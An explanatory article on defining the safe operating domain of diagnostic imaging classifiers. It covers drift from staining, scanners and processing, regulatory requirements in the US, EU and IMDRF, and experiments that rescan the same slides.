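# Defining the safe operating domain of a diagnostic imaging model with controlled drift tests

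## What a safe operating domain is

The safe operating domain of a diagnostic imaging model is the set of imaging conditions under which evidence shows that the model meets its required performance. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture of a blood smear, tissue section, retina or breast and returns a diagnosis or score. Its developers train and validate it on images from particular laboratories, made with particular stains, microscopes, scanners and software. If another laboratory makes its images differently, the classifier's error rate can change even if the patients and their diseases are the same.

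The change can be large. Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, cite a commercial screening system whose maker claimed that it correctly cleared at least 63.5% of healthy cases, but which cleared 12% in independent validation. Earlier reviewers attributed the gap partly to differences in slide preparation, scanner and stain. Developers can test for such effects before release by changing the imaging process in a known way and measuring how the model's performance changes. These methods are drift controls, and their results help define the safe operating domain.

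### From specimen to classifier

Variation begins when the sample is prepared, before any image is taken. For a tissue slide, a laboratory fixes the sample, embeds it, cuts it into thin slices and mounts them on glass, and the slices differ in thickness. Cell samples vary with the method used to spread them. In cervical screening, the ThinPrep system filters cells onto the slide by vacuum, while SurePath separates them in a centrifuge and uses a different preservative. Sultana and colleagues report an experiment in which networks trained on SurePath images exceeded 90% accuracy on other SurePath images but fell to as little as 60.29% on ThinPrep images, even after an adaptation step meant to close the gap.

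The cervical cells are then stained with the Papanicolaou stain, which uses five dyes. Its final colour depends on the age of the reagents, the time in each bath, the room temperature and the pH of the local water. A colour camera records only three channels, so the amounts of the five dyes cannot be recovered from the pixel values, and different combinations of cell state and stain strength can produce the same values.

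One well-documented example of the optical part of the chain is the instrument that Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) used in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* to photograph white cells in stained blood smears from healthy people. A halogen lamp lit the slide through a condenser, a lens that concentrates light on the specimen, and filters at 450, 525 and 620 nanometres passed blue, green and red light. A lamp's light changes as the lamp ages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates slide scanners as medical devices, says in *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016) that manufacturers should supply data on the expected change in a lamp's brightness and spectrum over one scan, one working day and the life of the device.

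The objective lens in the blood-smear microscope magnified 40 times and had a numerical aperture of 0.95, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. A higher numerical aperture resolves finer detail but leaves a shallower zone in focus, so a small focusing error blurs the nucleus. The team focused by maximising the variance of the pixel values, and measured a mechanical drift of 0.4 pixels per hour. A sensor recorded the light as 16-bit numbers, and the team cropped each frame to patches of 256 × 256 pixels, each containing one white cell.

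Each pixel of an ordinary colour sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the raw output looks like a grey picture with a grid over it. (The blood-smear team recorded the three colours separately and discarded pixels to imitate this pattern.) Software subtracts a constant offset (the black level), fills in the two missing colours at each pixel (demosaicing), adjusts white balance and colour, sharpens, removes noise, and finally applies gamma correction, which changes the brightness scale. Manufacturers choose different algorithms and settings for these steps, so one raw measurement can produce many slightly different pictures. An explicit mathematical description of the steps is called a data model, written Φ_Proc, and the diagnostic classifier that receives the result is the task model, Φ_Task. The prediction is therefore Φ_Task(Φ_Proc(x)), where x is the raw measurement.

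Making a whole-slide image, a digital scan of an entire glass slide, involves further steps. The scanner selects focus points, captures the slide in tiles or strips, and stitches these together, as the review *Computational pathology* describes. Scanner makers store the result in their own file formats. Researchers often cut out patches and save them as JPEG files, and the quality setting determines how much detail is lost.

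*Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* used three hospitals' scans of tissue stained for HER2, a protein that guides cancer treatment. The three scanners recorded 0.208, 0.235 and 0.241 micrometres per pixel, so a nucleus 10 micrometres wide would span about 48 pixels on the first and 41 on the last. The images also differed in colour tone, stain density and noise, though generally not enough to disturb a pathologist's reading. These differences could still affect a classifier, which may depend on features that a pathologist ignores. Inoue and Yagi (2020), in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, name specimen thickness, stain, scanner, viewing software and display as the five main causes of colour variation. The last two change what a pathologist sees but don't affect a classifier that takes the stored file directly.

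### Dataset drift and its kinds

Let X be an image and Y its label, for example a diagnosis. Images and labels follow a joint distribution P₁(X, Y) in development and P₂(X, Y) in use. Dataset drift means that P₁(X, Y) ≠ P₂(X, Y). Oala and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the raw measurements and labels stay the same, the processing Φ_Proc is replaced with another, and drift occurs if the joint distribution of processed images and labels changes. This excludes changes in stain and optics, but the exact change is known.

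The cause is harder to isolate in ordinary hospital data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image is an imperfect measurement of it. The paper distinguishes five kinds of shift by which part of the process changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
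| Acquisition | P(X given Z): how anatomy becomes an image | another scanner, resolution or protocol |
| Population | P(Z): whose anatomy the images show | different ages, sexes or genetics |
| Prevalence | P(Y): how common the disease is | more cases per hundred patients |
| Manifestation | P(Z given Y): how the disease alters the body | a different physical form of the same disease |
| Annotation | P(Y given X): what label an image receives | a different grading policy |

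Different kinds of shift often occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a brain-tumour model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients, then moved to clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines and younger patients. The change in scanner causes acquisition shift and the change in patient age causes population shift, so a fall in accuracy at the new clinics would not by itself show how much the scanner contributed.

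Misidentifying why a model's outputs have changed can do harm. Suppose a model that used to flag 10 of every 100 slides begins to flag 20. The disease may have become more common, or the laboratory may have changed its stain. If only prevalence changed, a light recalibration of the model's outputs can often correct the problem. If the images changed instead, the same recalibration may drastically worsen calibration and clinical performance, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024).

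A controlled test avoids this ambiguity by keeping the same patients and changing only the imaging. It must also keep the original labels. Altering the photograph doesn't change a biopsy result, but an expert who labels cells by eye might label a blurred or darker picture differently. Having the expert relabel every altered image would mix annotation shift with the acquisition shift the test is meant to measure.

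### Where the idea of an operating domain comes from

Aircraft designers have long specified a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed relative to the speed of sound) at which an aircraft must operate properly. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, examine how the envelope changes when part of the aircraft's software is a learned model. In their example, the specification, the data and actual use give three different regions. Engineers specify a take-off component for speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. They have too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to 0 feet and above. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, and a fleet that includes them would operate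 up to perhaps Mach 0.5.

The more familiar term, operational design domain, comes from automated driving. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) credits the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership with first proposing it. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, follows the driving standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on geography, time of day and road type. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the concept to AI systems in general, arguing that nobody can assess a system's risks across every conceivable use. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

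The method is fairly easy to apply to images when the relevant settings are few and measurable. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a weld-defect classifier for which experts set acceptable limits on image brightness, rotation (−30° to +30°) and displacement of the piece (up to 5 millimetres). A pathology laboratory could similarly set a permitted range for resolution or focus error. The permitted range for one setting may depend on another, since a model might tolerate a pale stain or a slight blur but fail on the two together.

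Pilots have instruments for altitude and airspeed, but a slide often reaches the classifier with no record of how old the dye was or how the scanner processed the colours. Sultana and colleagues examined the documentation of 28 cervical cytology datasets and found that it omitted the scanning mode for 57.1% of them, the file format for 60.7%, and whether the colours had been normalised for 78.6%. Three quarters mentioned the staining protocol, but only 7.1% described it in detail. Hospitals may keep better internal records, but a developer who validates a model on research datasets like these cannot state the tested conditions precisely.

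Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the operating domain according to the listed parameters but belong outside it because the list omits a parameter that matters. For example, a slide with the approved scanner, magnification and stain name could still be novel if the laboratory's water had shifted the colour of the dye.

There is also less theory to rely on. According to FDA's *Digital Pathology Program* page, very few studies have linked the technical performance of a digital pathology system to diagnostic performance. A measured change in lamp spectrum therefore does not give an expected number of missed cancers, so someone has to run the classifier and count them. For the same reason, a safe operating domain is a stronger claim than the operational design domain used in driving, because it requires evidence that the system handles the specified conditions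 and not just that engineers designed it to.

### Measures of performance

Suppose a model reads 1,000 images, 100 from people with a disease and 900 from people without it. It flags 90 images from each group.

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears: 810 / 900 = 90%.
- The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that really have the disease. It equals twice the true positives, divided by that same number plus the false positives and the missed cases: 180 / (180 + 90 + 10) = 0.64.
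- Expected calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The tester sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 600 predictions have 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and 400 have 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

F1 depends on how common the disease is, so comparing it between sites needs care. If half of the 1,000 people had the disease and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its F1 would rise from 0.64 to 0.90. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns of the same effect for accuracy and adds that a model needs recalibration after prevalence changes. A difference in F1 between two scanners is therefore informative about the scanners only if the mix of cases is the same.

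### The working definition

Write θ for the imaging settings: stain, scanner, focus, processing and whatever else the developer can specify. Let s₀ be the performance floor, the lowest acceptable sensitivity, specificity or other score. Let L(θ) be a lower confidence bound, computed from tests at θ, on the model's performance for the intended patients. The safe operating domain is

D = {θ : L(θ) ≥ s₀}

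that is, every setting at which performance is at or above the floor with the stated confidence. If there are floors for both sensitivity and specificity, a setting must pass both. An untested setting has no bound and stays outside D unless some further argument supplies one, for example about settings that lie between two tested ones. The definition is also tied to a patient population: the same scanner could pass for adults and fail for children.

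An invented example with a single setting shows the difference between four things that are easily confused. A classifier detects abnormal cells in blood smears, and the setting is stain strength, θ, with 1.0 as the reference laboratory's normal level. The floor is 90% sensitivity, with 95% confidence. The intended use is "stained blood smears from adults", with no mention of strength. The manufacturer's claimed domain runs from 0.7 to 1.3. The tested domain consists of five strengths, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with 200 abnormal smears at each. The true safe region runs from 0.75 to 1.25, which is known only because the example is invented.

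At strength 0.8 the model detects 189 of the 200 abnormal smears, or 94.5%. The one-sided Wilson bound, a standard lower limit for a proportion, is 91.2%, so this setting passes. Suppose the model does better at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 1.2 it detects 184, or 92%, but the bound is 88.3%, so the setting is excluded from the domain. The model is in fact safe there, and a larger test could show it, because detecting 92% of 800 smears would raise the bound to 90.3%. A smear at 0.7 falls within the intended use and the manufacturer's claim, but no test covers that strength, and the model's sensitivity there is below the floor.

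Even the result at 1.0 depends on settings that the test left out of θ. If the test used one microscope with a new lamp for all the smears, the 200 results contain no information about how the model performs with an old lamp.

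## How regulators and manufacturers specify the domain

Manufacturers state a model's domain in words, spread over an intended-use statement, instructions for use and a summary of the tests. The intended-use statement gives the disease, the patients or specimens, and the person who will use the result. Other passages cover compatible cameras or scanners, how to take the image, the minimum image quality, exclusions and known limitations. A hospital has to read all of these to find out whether its images fall inside the domain.

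Two US authorisations illustrate such statements. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Paige Prostate marks areas of a prostate biopsy that look suspicious for cancer, and a pathologist then makes the diagnosis.

| Part of the domain | IDx-DR (2018) | Paige Prostate (2021) |
|---|---|---|
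| Patients or specimens | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | Prostate needle biopsies fixed in formalin, embedded in paraffin and stained with haematoxylin and eosin |
| Imaging device | Topcon NW400 camera | Philips Ultra Fast Scanner |
| Output | More than mild retinopathy detected, or not detected | Whether the image is suspicious for cancer, and where |
| Who decides what follows | The primary-care provider, who refers positive cases | The pathologist, after reviewing the whole case |

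Each authorisation names a single imaging device. Neither statement of intended use gives a numerical range for brightness, focus, colour or stain strength.

The retinal device also has an acquisition protocol and a quality check. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc. If the software rates them as inadequate, it prompts the operator to retake them, and it gives no diagnosis if the new ones also fail. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the device at ten primary-care sites in the trial behind the authorisation, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). It returned a result for 819 of the 852 participants who had a reference diagnosis, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Those two figures describe only images that passed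 the check. If a clinic's lens is dirty and the check detects that kind of fault, the device should therefore fail to return results more often before it misses more disease.

### Named devices and measurable ranges

A manufacturer can describe compatible equipment by name ("scanner A or scanner B") or by measurable properties ("0.20 to 0.25 micrometres per pixel"), and the choice affects which images fall within the domain.

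The three hospital scanners in the HER2 study described earlier all fall within that range of pixel sizes. If a model performed well on all three, its manufacturer could make either kind of claim. Under a claim based on the range, a fourth scanner with a pixel size of 0.22 would qualify immediately, even if it sharpened edges more strongly or rendered the stain in a different shade. The manufacturer could add limits on sharpness, colour error and noise, but would have to know that these are the properties that matter and test the model at different levels of each.

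Naming a device specifies its lens, sensor, light source and colour processing, including features that nobody has thought to measure. This is useful when the developer doesn't know which of these the classifier depends on. But two laboratories with the same scanner may still use different focus modes or compression settings, or have lamps of different ages, and a software update may alter the colours on both scanners. Naming the device also doesn't specify anything about the slide.

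A manufacturer can combine these descriptions, for example by naming the scanner and its software version, specifying the magnification and compression, and setting a minimum focus score for each slide. The combined description takes longer to write and is harder for a laboratory to follow, but it matches the set of conditions θ that the manufacturer tested much more closely.

### The international draft

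The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators work out common principles, covers both equipment and settings in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), known as N93 and dated 7 April. The draft calls for training, tuning and validation data that represent everything a model should encounter in clinical use, including patients, diseases, "data acquisition equipment and their parameters" and the sites that collect the data. Images from ten identical scanners, all on factory settings, would represent the equipment fairly well but would show very little of how its parameters vary.

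Where a manufacturer can't reasonably obtain representative data, IMDRF recommends telling users about the gap and its possible effect on performance. The manufacturer can then compensate with extra validation at the local site, cautious labelling, or "bridging" evidence that connects existing results to the new setting. The passage is mainly about under-represented patient groups, but the same remedies would suit a scanner missing from the test set.

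Removing bad images from a dataset can unintentionally narrow the domain. The draft advises that cleaned data should still resemble clinical inputs, and that manufacturers should use the anomalies they find to plan for similar ones after release. Suppose a test team discards 40 blurred slides out of 1,000. The measured sensitivity then applies only to slides that would pass the same inspection. If a laboratory sends every slide to the model, and its slides are like the original 1,000, about 4% of them will be outside the tested domain.

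The part of N93 closest to drift controls concerns robustness, a model's ability to keep performing when conditions are less than ideal. IMDRF suggests using stress tests and sensitivity analysis to measure how the model responds to noise, outliers and other input changes. Developers can use the results to strengthen the model. They can also, in effect, turn the results into a stated domain by telling users the model's "operational bounds and limitations", so that users avoid conditions it can't handle.

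IMDRF doesn't specify which settings to vary, how far to vary them, how many cases to test at each, or how large a drop in performance marks a limit of the domain. When manufacturers judge whether measured performance is good enough, IMDRF asks them to consider how serious the disease is, whether other steps in the clinical workflow would catch an error, and how directly the output leads to action. Two models with identical results under blur could therefore have different domains. A retinal screener that acts alone might need a higher minimum performance, and so a tighter limit on blur, than software whose output a pathologist checks against the slide.

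Many drift tests use altered images, so IMDRF's advice on augmented and synthetic data applies to them. Augmentation changes a real image, for example by rotating an X-ray or adjusting its brightness, while synthetic data come from a simulation or generative process. IMDRF says both can be useful but may not reflect the complexity of real images, and it especially doubts that synthetic data can replace human data in validation. Manufacturers should document how they made the data, how they used them and why they suit the purpose, and can tag each item when they create it to keep it traceable. Whether regulators will accept the data depends on the jurisdiction. A convincing justification for a simulated focus error would probably include evidence that the model responds in the same way to real slides scanned out of focus by a known amount.

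The draft also advises manufacturers to have a way to check, at installation, that a site's inputs meet the device's specifications, because differences in scanner model and operating system can significantly affect performance. For a simple installation, a trial on the site's past cases together with control data may be enough. Some devices let a site choose among settings that the manufacturer has validated, and others allow retraining on local data. Retraining changes the model, so the earlier test results no longer apply to it exactly.

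N93 ends with an appendix on labelling. The items most relevant to imaging are:

- compatibility requirements for inputs, where applicable
- preparatory steps before use
- the populations and conditions for which the device is suitable, with known limitations
- measured performance, overall and by subgroup
- the test conditions and datasets used before marketing

The list has no explicit entry for scanner model, acquisition settings or numerical bounds. A manufacturer could meet the compatibility item with a file format, a list of scanners or a detailed protocol, and these would give a hospital very different amounts of information. The appendix also does not explicitly require the results of robustness tests, although the main text recommends telling users about the bounds found in those tests.

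IMDRF describes N93 as neither regulation nor guidance, and each country may adopt all, some or none of it. IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* working-group page still lists N93 as under development, and IMDRF does not appear to have published a final version since the April draft.

### United States

FDA's general advice on AI devices is also a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), issued that January, covers what a manufacturer should include in a marketing application and is labelled "Not for implementation". FDA put finalising it on a second-tier list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency had moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027 and aimed to finalise it within twelve months.

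According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the draft asks for performance results in subgroups, which should generally include clinical site and image-acquisition equipment as well as sex, age and disease characteristics. An overall figure can hide poor performance in one subgroup. For example, a hypothetical model that finds 864 of 900 cancers on scanner A (96%) and 80 of 100 on scanner B (80%) has an overall sensitivity of 94.4%, above a floor of 90%, even though its sensitivity on scanner B is well below that floor. This can happen because a model has learned features peculiar to one scanner or clinic, an example of bias that MedTech Dive mentions in its account of the draft.

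Where feasible, manufacturers should also test whether the output stays the same when someone repeats the measurement under the same conditions (repeatability) or changed conditions (reproducibility). FDA Law Blog lists clinical images, simulated data and phantoms (manufactured objects with known properties) among the possible test materials, so a US application can include controlled imaging experiments. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* lists model inputs, development data, performance data, known limitations and installation instructions among the recommended contents of the label. FDA suggests presenting them in a model card, a short standard summary of the model.

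Binding requirements come from special controls, which FDA attaches to a class of moderate-risk devices. The agency usually writes them when it authorises the first device of a new kind, and later products in the class must meet them too. IDx-DR led to the controls for retinal diagnostic software, in section 886.1100 of the federal device regulations. A manufacturer must describe how the camera's characteristics are expected to affect performance and give minimum camera specifications. It must also train users to take good images, measure precision under the expected conditions of use, and warn on the label about acquisition factors that reduce image quality.

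Minimum specifications are a step towards defining the domain as a measurable range. A retinal device could specify resolution, field of view and image quality, and accept any camera that meets those requirements. IDx-DR's authorisation still names one camera, so the requirement to analyse the hardware hasn't by itself led to a domain defined by such measurements.

Paige Prostate led to the controls in section 864.3750 for software that assists pathologists. These require the intended-use statement to identify the specimen type, the inputs and the necessary equipment, such as scanners and viewing software. The manufacturer must also run a precision study with several input devices and measure the variation between operators, between sites, within one scanner and between scanners. The study can show that two scanners produce different results from the same tissue, but not necessarily which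 setting caused the difference or how much further that setting could change before the model failed, because ordinary variation among well-maintained scanners may cover only a small part of the possible range.

Adding a second scanner model to an authorised device can require new evidence and a new FDA review, unless the agency has already approved the change through a predetermined change control plan.

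### European Union

European law divides diagnostic image classifiers between two regulations. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that reads retinal photographs or X-rays. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022, generally covers software that reads slides of tissue or blood. Older products that meet certain conditions have longer to comply, in some cases until the end of 2028 under the first regulation and the end of 2029 under the second.

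Both regulations require a device to perform reliably in its intended use. If it works with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe, and the manufacturer must tell users about any restrictions on the combination. The instructions for use must contain enough information to identify suitable equipment. As in the United States, a manufacturer can provide this as a list of models or a technical specification. Neither regulation sets a numerical tolerance for stain, focus or scanner colour.

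The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need certification by an independent body, as most diagnostic classifiers do. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. The manufacturer must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the accuracy and robustness found in testing, any foreseeable circumstances that could change them and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. A change of scanner or stain that lowers sensitivity would fit that description of a foreseeable circumstance, so a manufacturer whose drift tests show this effect would have a strong reason to include the results in the instructions.

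Under the Act as adopted, these duties would begin to apply to medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The duties in the two device regulations don't depend on when the Act's duties begin.

### Risk management and the force of a label

Regulators in many countries expect manufacturers to follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion for machine learning. The companion doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI.

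The companion adds no new process to ISO 14971, but the existing process affects how a manufacturer should treat a domain boundary. The August 2025 draft of the companion, ISO's *Medical devices*, puts safe design first among risk controls, followed by protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and then information and training for users. A model that performs equally well on approved and unapproved scanners is a safer design. Software that reads the scanner model from the image file and rejects images from an unapproved scanner is a protective measure, and a sentence in the instructions naming the approved scanner is information for users. A manufacturer should therefore consider the first two options before relying on the label alone.

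The process also covers foreseeable misuse. An obvious example is a laboratory that replaces its scanner but keeps using the old software, particularly if the new scanner's files open without an error message. When a manufacturer can't estimate how likely a harm is, ISO recommends judging the risk by severity alone, and a missed cancer is a severe harm.

Under ISO's draft, manufacturers may restrict the intended use where performance differs between groups, and should document the acceptable range of performance and disclose important differences. The draft's examples concern groups of patients, but one suggested test has the same logic as a drift control. The tester changes only the age, race or sex in a patient record and compares the two diagnoses. The draft also permits synthetic data in tests of whether a risk control works under simulated conditions of use. A developer could feed the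 software artificially blurred slides to test whether its quality check rejects them, but this would not be enough to establish the model's true sensitivity.

A later draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), adds that fixing the acceptance criteria during early development keeps the test results from influencing them. Otherwise, a developer who finds 88% sensitivity on one scanner could lower the required minimum from 90% to 87% to keep that scanner in the operating domain.

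The published specification won't settle where a boundary should lie. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary from a testing and certification organisation, praises the specification's table of hazards but finds that it rarely explains at what level a hazard becomes a problem or how to measure it. The specification mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift but gives no method for choosing them. NSF also finds it unclear whether the exclusion of generative AI covers classifiers built on foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that developers reuse for many tasks. Manufacturers of such classifiers will have to decide whether the specification applies and justify their decision.

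### What hospitals can see

A hospital choosing a model may have only the public summary of the model's authorisation. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices that FDA had authorised and found no reported multi-site assessment for 93 of them. Only 41 summaries gave the number of test sites, and 12 of those reported one or two. The count is several years old and covers sites, not scanners or settings. A missing number doesn't prove that a manufacturer tested at one site, since FDA may have received details that the summary omits, but the hospital can't see those details.

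The number of sites is a poor guide to the range of imaging conditions. Twenty hospitals might all use the same scanner with its default settings. A single research laboratory that scans each slide on six machines would give better evidence about scanners, although the hospitals would give better evidence about variation among patients and staff. A useful summary would report the number of sites and scanners, along with the settings and performance of each scanner.

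Public information is also uneven in Europe. The Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most software that reads retinal photographs or X-rays. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation requires a summary for its two highest classes, which include devices for diagnosing cancer. A hospital may therefore find a public summary for a slide classifier but not for its retinal software, though it can ask the supplier for the instructions and test data.

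### The case for and against narrow device lists

A list of approved scanners is easy to check. The laboratory compares the label with its machine, the regulator compares the label with the test report, and an investigator can later find out whether a missed cancer was imaged with an approved combination. If the domain is instead specified as a range of optical properties, someone must measure those properties at each site, using instruments and methods that agree with the manufacturer's.

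A list of scanners also requires less theory. So little research links a scanner's technical performance to diagnosis that a manufacturer usually can't infer from a specification sheet that the model will be safe on an untested scanner. It can test the model on that scanner and add the scanner to the list if the model passes.

That is a reasonable argument for starting with named devices, but it puts hospitals with other equipment at a disadvantage. A clinic may have to buy a particular camera to use an authorised retinal model, or do without automated screening. Each additional device also adds work and expense for the manufacturer. Even if it reuses the same 200 abnormal slides, testing five scanners at three settings each requires 3,000 scans, and the laboratory has to obtain all five machines. A small manufacturer could reasonably decide to test one scanner, even if the model would perform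 well on all five.

A short list can also make laboratories too confident in the scanner it names. If a laboratory reads the label as approval of every image from that scanner, regardless of lamp, compression setting or stain, it assumes a wider domain than was tested.

A list of named devices is the safer default because little is known about which image properties matter. The list should include the settings used in validation and, where controlled tests support them, limits on focus, colour or other measured properties. Manufacturers can extend it as more evidence becomes available. A manufacturer that replaces the list with a general specification needs stronger evidence, including successful tests on scanners that meet the specification but that the developers didn't use to write it.

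## Experiments that restain or rescan the same tissue

Before adding a scanner or stain to a model's domain, a developer needs to know how it changes the model's results. The most direct experiment is to make two images of the same specimen, changing only one step, and run the model on both. If the diagnosis changes, the cause is either the altered step or the ordinary variation that occurs even when the procedure is repeated unchanged.

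### What stays the same

A glass slide can be scanned repeatedly, so the scanner is the easiest part of the process to isolate. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five machines, producing 1,920 images. The cells, tissue thickness and dye are the same in all five images of a slide. Two of the machines were the same model, a Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XR, so comparing them provides a baseline for scanners that should agree. The team resampled every image to 0.435 micrometres per pixel, so differences in pixel size should have little effect on the comparison. A difference between two machines still doesn't show which component caused it.

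Staining is harder to isolate because a laboratory can't apply 13 different staining recipes to one slice of tissue. It instead uses serial sections, which are slices cut one after another from the same block. Neighbouring sections show the same tissue structure but not exactly the same cells, and the differences grow with distance. Thirty sections of 4 micrometres span 120 micrometres, twelve times the width of a 10-micrometre nucleus, so a small group of cancer cells could appear in the first section and be absent from the last.

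Sections can also differ in thickness. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features in Whole Slide Images*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking thyroid tissue from 16 patients. One technician cut each block twice at each of eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, and all 256 slides went through one staining run and one scanner. Thicker sections were darker, and the outlines of their nuclei were less distinct. They were also more blurred, probably because the scanner had trouble choosing a plane of focus.

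Diagnostic laboratories generally cut tissue sections 2 to 5 micrometres thick. Even within that range, Shah and colleagues found that nuclei in 2- and 5-micrometre sections differed significantly in brightness from those in 3-micrometre sections. They measured image features and did not run a diagnostic classifier, so their study gives no error rate. The brightness differences are still a reason to have one technician cut all the sections for a staining experiment before any go to other laboratories.

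### Equal accuracy, different diagnoses

Paired images allow a comparison that overall accuracy can't provide. Suppose a laboratory scans 200 biopsy slides on scanners A and B, 100 with cancer and 100 without. On each scanner, an invented model flags 90 of the cancers and clears 90 of the healthy slides. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are therefore 90% on both. Matching the results slide by slide gives this table:

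| Slides | Correct on both | Correct on A only | Correct on B only | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with cancer | 82 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 without cancer | 82 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| All 200 | 164 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

The diagnosis changes between scanners on 32 slides, or 16%. Eight patients with cancer get the right result only on scanner A, and another eight only on scanner B. With the same 90% accuracy on each scanner, the number of changed diagnoses could have ranged from 0, if the model made the same 20 errors on both, to 40, if it made its errors on entirely different slides.

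Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here the outputs agree on 168 of 200 slides, so pₒ = 0.84. The model flags half the slides on each scanner, so unrelated outputs would agree half the time, and pₑ = 0.5. Kappa is then 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Scanners A and B would pass or fail a performance floor together, since the floor applies to each setting separately. Agreement between them is still worth measuring because, in this example, the scanner affects many individual results. The gains and losses happen to cancel here, but they might not in a laboratory with a different mix of cases.

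Some of the 32 changes might also have occurred if the laboratory had scanned every slide twice on scanner A. Saillard, Dubois and colleagues (2023) made both comparisons in *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*. MSIntuit screens for microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect that affects the choice of treatment for bowel cancer. It either rules the defect out or flags the patient for a standard test. The team scanned slides from 600 consecutive patients on a Philips and a Ventana scanner, neither of which had supplied training images.

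MSIntuit had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88 on both scanners. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores from the two scanners had a correlation of 0.98, and kappa for the final category was 0.82. MSIntuit ruled out about 40% of slides on each scanner, so this kappa implies that roughly 9% of slides changed category.

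The team also scanned 30 slides eight times each on the Philips machine. Agreement among the repeats was again 0.82, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two sets of results. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the scanner added little to the disagreement caused by rescanning alone. This stability depended on the model, since three other methods the team ran on the same slides had correlations between scanners of only 0.58 to 0.82.

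Saillard and colleagues set MSIntuit's cut-off score separately for each scanner, using 30 slides known to have the defect, so their results describe the software after local calibration. The software's quality check rejected 5% of the Ventana images for containing too little tumour, but only 2% of the Philips images of the same slides. The AUC comparison covers only the 536 slides that passed on both scanners, so it leaves out some of the slides on which the scanners differed.

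AUC can miss differences between scanners because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. If scanner B added 0.1 to every score, AUC would stay the same, but patients just below the cut-off would move above it. Thiringer and colleagues tested 13 foundation models and an older network on tasks such as grading tumours and predicting hormone-receptor status. AUC remained largely similar across the five scanners, but calibration shifted, so a model's predicted probability for a patient could depend on the scanner. None of the models was reliably robust, and larger or newer ones weren't consistently better.

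An average over several scanners can also hide one bad pair. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five machines and used a network to outline cancer and the surrounding tissue. They measured the overlap between the outlines for each of the ten pairs of scanners, with 100% meaning identical outlines. When the network had no special training for consistency, the overlap averaged 84.9% but was only 75.6% for the worst pair.

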